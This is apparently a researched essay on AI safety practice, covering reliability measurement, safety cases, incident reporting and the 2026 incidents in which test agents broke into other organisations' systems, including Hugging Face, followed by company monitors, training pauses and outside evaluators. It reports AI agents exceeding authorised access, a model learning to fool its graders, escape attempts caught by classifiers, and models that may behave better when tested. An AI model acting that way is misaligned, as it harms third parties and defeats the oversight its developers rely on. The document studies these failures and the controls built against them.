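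Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over two years, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models still performed well when a tool broke, but some did much worse when someone only reworded the request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not always better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

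Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion, and measuring reliability proved error-prone. The team's first formula scored a task zero if its five attempts disagreed at all, until outside readers pointed out the mistake. Agents could also access a file containing the answers to one of the benchmarks. The team has fixed both problems.

Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal. This seriously limits the use of reliability measures in judging whether advanced AI is safe, because a system that always deceived its developers would be perfectly consistent.

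### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company has to convince a regulator instead of just following a list of rules. British nuclear operators developed the practice after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. A public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore platforms, and British regulations have required them since the early 1990s.

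Every safety case connects a claim to its evidence through an argument. The airline might claim that its chatbot's advice will never cost a customer more than $500. It could argue that the chatbot always shows the official rule and passes questions about larger sums to a person. As evidence, it could report that the chatbot did both in 3,000 test conversations. A reviewer can ask whether all 3,000 were in English, or whether customers read the rule. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that established safety cases also assess how much confidence each argument deserves, and that engineers maintain the cases throughout a system's life.

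In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues set out four kinds of argument a developer could make for the safety of an advanced AI system. The system might be incapable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls might prevent one, the system might be trustworthy despite being capable, or trustworthy AI advisers might judge it safe. That year the British AI safety institute and its partners wrote a template for arguing that a model can't hack well enough to do serious damage, and Anthropic published three sketches of safety arguments for more dangerous models. The British institute helped to write further sketches in 2025, one based on controls and another on training AI systems to debate each other. Most of these arguments concerned hypothetical systems.

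The easiest safety argument to test is that a model isn't capable enough to cause harm, but this stops being true as models improve. A safety case based on low Cybench scores would have failed by the time a model solved every task it attempted.

In a 2025 safety case about real models, Google DeepMind argued that the models couldn't do severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against their developers, because they did badly on tests of stealth and of understanding their own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of this safety case. The reviewers considered it an excellent example for trying out a review process, but they found important gaps when they judged it by the standard that a release decision demands. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular.

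Critics have long said that safety cases encourage people to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. Leveson would rather ask engineers to show how a system could be unsafe, which is the purpose of hazard analysis.

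DeepMind's reviewers expect outside review to counter this bias and the developer's financial interest in a favourable answer. They also worry that published criticism could discourage companies from sharing safety cases. A voluntary system has no good way to prevent this, whereas an oil company can't avoid criticism by withholding its safety case from the regulator. Outside review can't remove the bias completely, because if a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, the developer and the reviewers will both have misleading evidence.

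### What pilots report and AI companies don't

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 to provide one.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and cabin crew can voluntarily and confidentially report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system because, unlike the aviation regulator, it has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), which proposes similar reporting for AI in finance,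 notes that the protection doesn't extend to gross negligence. Pilots also have a personal reason to take part, since their own safety is at stake when they fly.

The reports remain useful for decades. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that uses them to suggest new hazards to engineers. The reports show what can go wrong, but NASA says they can't be used to estimate the total number of problems or a stable trend, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out.

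AI incident databases took inspiration from aviation but mostly collect news stories. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and a similar one, AIAAIC, held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). In one incident in the AI Incident Database, an eating disorder helpline's chatbot advised users to diet. Anyone can submit a report to either database, but neither offers an incentive to.

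Such an entry can warn other helplines, but it is much less useful to an engineer because it lacks the activity logs, system details and information about tools that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls essential. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that specialist teams investigate aviation accidents, while the AI databases have no investigators. *The Agent Incident Registry* requires each entry to record how an agent failed, which should help, but the registry still depends on somebody disclosing the incidents.

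AI incident databases also lack most near misses. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that aviation databases record near misses alongside accidents because they reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt. The AI Incident Database accepts them too, but it relies largely on news reports, and journalists seldom hear about near misses.

Pan and colleagues also complain that the databases don't record how much people use AI. Suppose a database lists 20 accidents with AI agents one year and 40 the next. If people used agents three times as much in the second year, the accident rate fell by a third.

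The incident reports that the EU AI Act requires should contain much more detail than a news story, since a draft of its code of practice asked for the chain of events and the root cause. But they go to an authority that can punish the company, so they don't give employees the protection that makes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) work. An AI version of ASRS would need an independent organisation to receive the reports and a promise that staff won't be penalised for sending them. Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a description of an unusual failure could easily identify one of them.

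### Obstacles that money wouldn't remove

A developer with ample money and strong reasons to be careful could run each test many times, record how long its agents work, and give someone the authority to fix each hazard. It could also pay outsiders to challenge its safety case and protect employees who report near misses. The obstacles are effort and incentives, and other industries have overcome similar ones, often because the law required it.

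The same developer would still have no complete specification for a general-purpose agent. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition is hard to apply to agents because an agent can get the right result in an unsafe way, and because it will encounter websites and instructions that nobody listed in advance. The problem is much smaller for a product with one job, such as a refund chatbot, so it is an obstacle in principle mainly for general-purpose models.

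Rabanser and colleagues hope that better measurements will eventually lead to better definitions, even for general-purpose agents. There is precedent for this in software engineering, where engineers counted defects before they had mature theories of reliability.

Stable failure rates may be harder to achieve. Engineers can predict how next year's pumps will fail from how last year's did, if the design and conditions stay the same. An AI model's failure rate can change whenever the developer updates it, users find new tasks for it or an attacker discovers a new trick. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change to the model, its instructions or its tools as a repair, and repeating the affected tests. This would keep evidence about familiar failures up to date, but it can't give a rate for a failure that first appears in a more capable model. Retesting also relies on the system behaving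 the same way in a test as in real use, which is a safe assumption about a pump but not about advanced AI.

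## Which tools and norms were taken up after the AI incidents of 2026

Some of the most serious AI accidents of 2026 happened during tests. Between spring and autumn, AI agents from several developers got into other organisations' computers without permission, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases involving Anthropic's Claude models and testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

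These incidents are a first test of two predictions. Advocates of early preparation expect people in a crisis to use methods already available. Sceptics of voluntary safety expect companies to abandon a norm once keeping it would make them fall behind a competitor.

### What the companies say went wrong

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates of the best-known case. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how serious this behaviour was, and testing resumed. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The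 company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in and almost eight weeks after the first sign of trouble.

OpenAI already had several precautions that it hadn't applied to these tests. The models it sells run with standing instructions and filters. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual set-up, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which it used on many training runs but not on the tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The version it had in July might have done worse, because the current one may benefit from what OpenAI learned from the incident.

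The benchmark the agents were working on, ExploitGym, was part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Unsolved tasks make a benchmark attractive to researchers, but an agent that can't solve one and keeps trying may look for a solution in systems it isn't authorized to access.

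Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found incidents of its own. The earliest had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring tightening its security, but that work had not covered tests, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic also says that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

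A safety engineer would recognise most of these gaps. OpenAI faced previously unknown software flaws, but both companies ran their tests without protections that they used elsewhere.

### A pledge removed before the crisis

The best-known voluntary norm had weakened months earlier. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to its *Transparency Hub*. In the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Other developers wrote similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three it reviewed all set conditions for halting development.

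In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Under the new policy it would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that danger could now grow gradually without any single moment that triggered an alarm.

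Anthropic now publishes its safety goals in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and issues regular risk reports. The August 2026 report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). These documents give outsiders more to read, but they don't commit the company to stopping.

This is strong evidence for the sceptics, because Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason. But the company stopped some of its training that summer even though no pledge required it to.

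### Pauses and closer monitoring

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, then paused training again in September after another incident. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training.

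Both companies had already interrupted their own work when they found problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company admitted its role in the attack, describes how OpenAI suspended staff access to a model after unexpected failures and later restored limited access. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its graders. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair.

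The summer's pauses are weaker evidence that a developer would stop alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at about the same time and neither gave the other much of a lead. Each company also decided for itself when to resume.

Monitoring has changed daily work more. OpenAI now requires it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Anthropic has built a similar classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

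These monitors are binding in that their results can stop work, though only the companies enforce them. They are also the best example of a tool prepared in advance and adopted in a crisis. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several companies, universities and research institutes published "Chain of Thought Monitorability", which urged developers to study and preserve the ability to read models' reasoning. OpenAI already monitored reasoning this way elsewhere, so it could require the same for tests within a month of admitting its role.

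### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI went further, saying in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

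*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The team running the training explains how it will contain and monitor the model and train it to behave. Another employee then looks for flaws in the team's argument and writes a dissent, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

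Researchers had proposed most of the basic idea well before the crisis. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) both covered decisions about training as well as release. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a company policy that called for an "affirmative case" that the developer had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. But the method wasn't ready to use without further work. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* still called the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

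The dissent addresses an old complaint that people write safety cases to confirm what they already believe, and the vetoes address another from Kroll and colleagues, who wanted organisations to decide in advance who can stop a launch. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases, now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. All of this is OpenAI's own account. A dissent that had changed a plan, or a veto that had stopped a run, would be much better evidence that the procedure works.

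### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Outsiders had tested models before, but usually from a greater distance. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a trick that hijacked the agent, they allowed an attack that worked about half the time. Evaluators had much less experience of following a company's work from the inside. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the July incident, two people from METR and one from another nonprofit spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose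 judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The science of testing AI models was also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings.

Companies and evaluators also had to settle who would decide what was published. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". But its unnamed sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication in early October. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it would keep the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted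 only to remove confidential information.

Another problem was Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

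OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

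Mowshowitz thinks these are useful projects by capable people, but says they provide far less access than an employee has. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can interview.

OpenAI's dismissal of three people in October may also make their colleagues reluctant to answer outside evaluators' questions, whatever the reason for the dismissals. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had led the 2025 paper on monitoring before joining OpenAI. They told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

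### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers that companies should have: controls that monitor their models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed.

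Little of this was new. In July 2023, seven companies had promised the White House internal and external testing. Banks have long used a similar system, the three lines of defence, which Jonas Schuett proposed for AI companies in a 2022 paper. These precedents made the accord easy to write, though there is no public evidence that its drafters used Schuett's work.

The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise with either a thorough investigation or a very lenient one.

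On 3 December the companies and the government agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committees to meet by then. In early December it was too soon to say whether they would meet these dates. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its four assessments towards the accord.

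### Laws from before the incidents

Most of the binding rules predate the incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but it takes effect in January 2027. According to Lawfare, both apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. By June 2026, Anthropic had also backed a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's testing duty 12 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, but that date had been set long before.

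These laws had already changed what companies wrote. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how its practices matched the Californian and European rules. The framework mainly covers models OpenAI has released, but it sometimes covers internal use where a model might get round human oversight. It did not prevent the July incident, in which an unreleased model did something close to this. California's law also has a gap, because it treats a loss of control as reportable mainly when somebody is killed or injured.

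A federal executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In mid-November Congress was still debating a bill that would require independent security audits.

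Officials have meanwhile used older laws. On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order safe testing and development and make the company pay for its violations, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet. If California wins, safe testing could become a legal duty for OpenAI without a new AI law.

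### Why these measures and not others

Counting from 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its role, its measures arrived in a revealing order.

| Measure | What existed beforehand | Days until announced or signed | Who decides what happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of all tests with tools | The same monitoring on other work | 28 | OpenAI's staff |
| Safety cases before training | Proposals and trial cases | 69 | OpenAI's senior leaders |
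| White House accord | Earlier pledges and banking practice | 70 | Each company |
| Four outside assessments | Shorter tests by outsiders | 118 | OpenAI, after reading the findings |

The measure that was closest to ready came first, as advocates of preparation would predict, but it was also the one OpenAI could run entirely by itself. The assessments, which gave outsiders the most access, came last and had narrower terms than Altman had promised. The timing therefore fits a second explanation equally well, that companies preferred the measures that let them keep the most control. They weren't simply choosing the cheapest measures, since monitoring takes a lot of computing power and the pauses delayed research.

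A safety tool can be available before a developer wants it. In the example from the case for mainstream research, the developer would buy the $20 million tool only if it thought the chance of an accident was above 8%. A developer whose estimate rose from 2% before July to 10% afterwards would therefore buy the tool at the same price. Something similar may have happened with monitoring. Earlier research gave OpenAI a tool it could install quickly, but the company didn't install it everywhere until an accident prompted it to.

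A third explanation is that companies acted because they feared the law. OpenAI announced its first pause and its monitoring rule in August, before California opened its formal investigation in September. It signed with its assessors on the day California sued, but had said in October that it was finalising the contracts. So the investigation can't have prompted the August measures, and the lawsuit can't have prompted the contracts. OpenAI could still have expected legal trouble as soon as it learned whose systems its agents had attacked, and the European Commission had just gained its enforcement powers.

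In hindsight, it is easy to find an earlier version of almost any measure, so the ideas that nobody adopted matter too. In June, before the July disclosures, Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, citing aviation as his example. By early December the federal government had adopted neither. A confidential reporting system like the one for pilots was also available to copy, but it isn't among the measures that OpenAI, Anthropic or the accord's signatories announced. Having an idea ready was clearly not enough to get it adopted, because the people choosing also had to be willing to accept it.

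Companies' internal records could show more clearly than their announcements which explanation is right. If an employee asked in June for monitoring on hacking tests and a manager refused because of the expense, cheaper tools might have prevented the attack. If nobody asked, a hazard analysis that covered the tests would have helped more. If lawyers' warnings came before each new measure, the threat of law would look more important than it does from the public dates.

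Comparing developers would also help show how much the law contributed to the adoption of monitoring. Californian and European law probably contributed less if companies with similar tools but little exposure to it added monitoring just as quickly, and more if only the exposed companies did.

The companies' next decisions will also be informative, because OpenAI now makes much the same argument about competition that Anthropic made in February. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI warned that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and proposed that developers adopt shared limits. Its new rules would face a harder test if a competitor released a better model while OpenAI still had one on hold. If OpenAI kept that model on hold and continued to spend the extra 20% on monitoring, that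 would be good evidence that a voluntary norm can survive competition.
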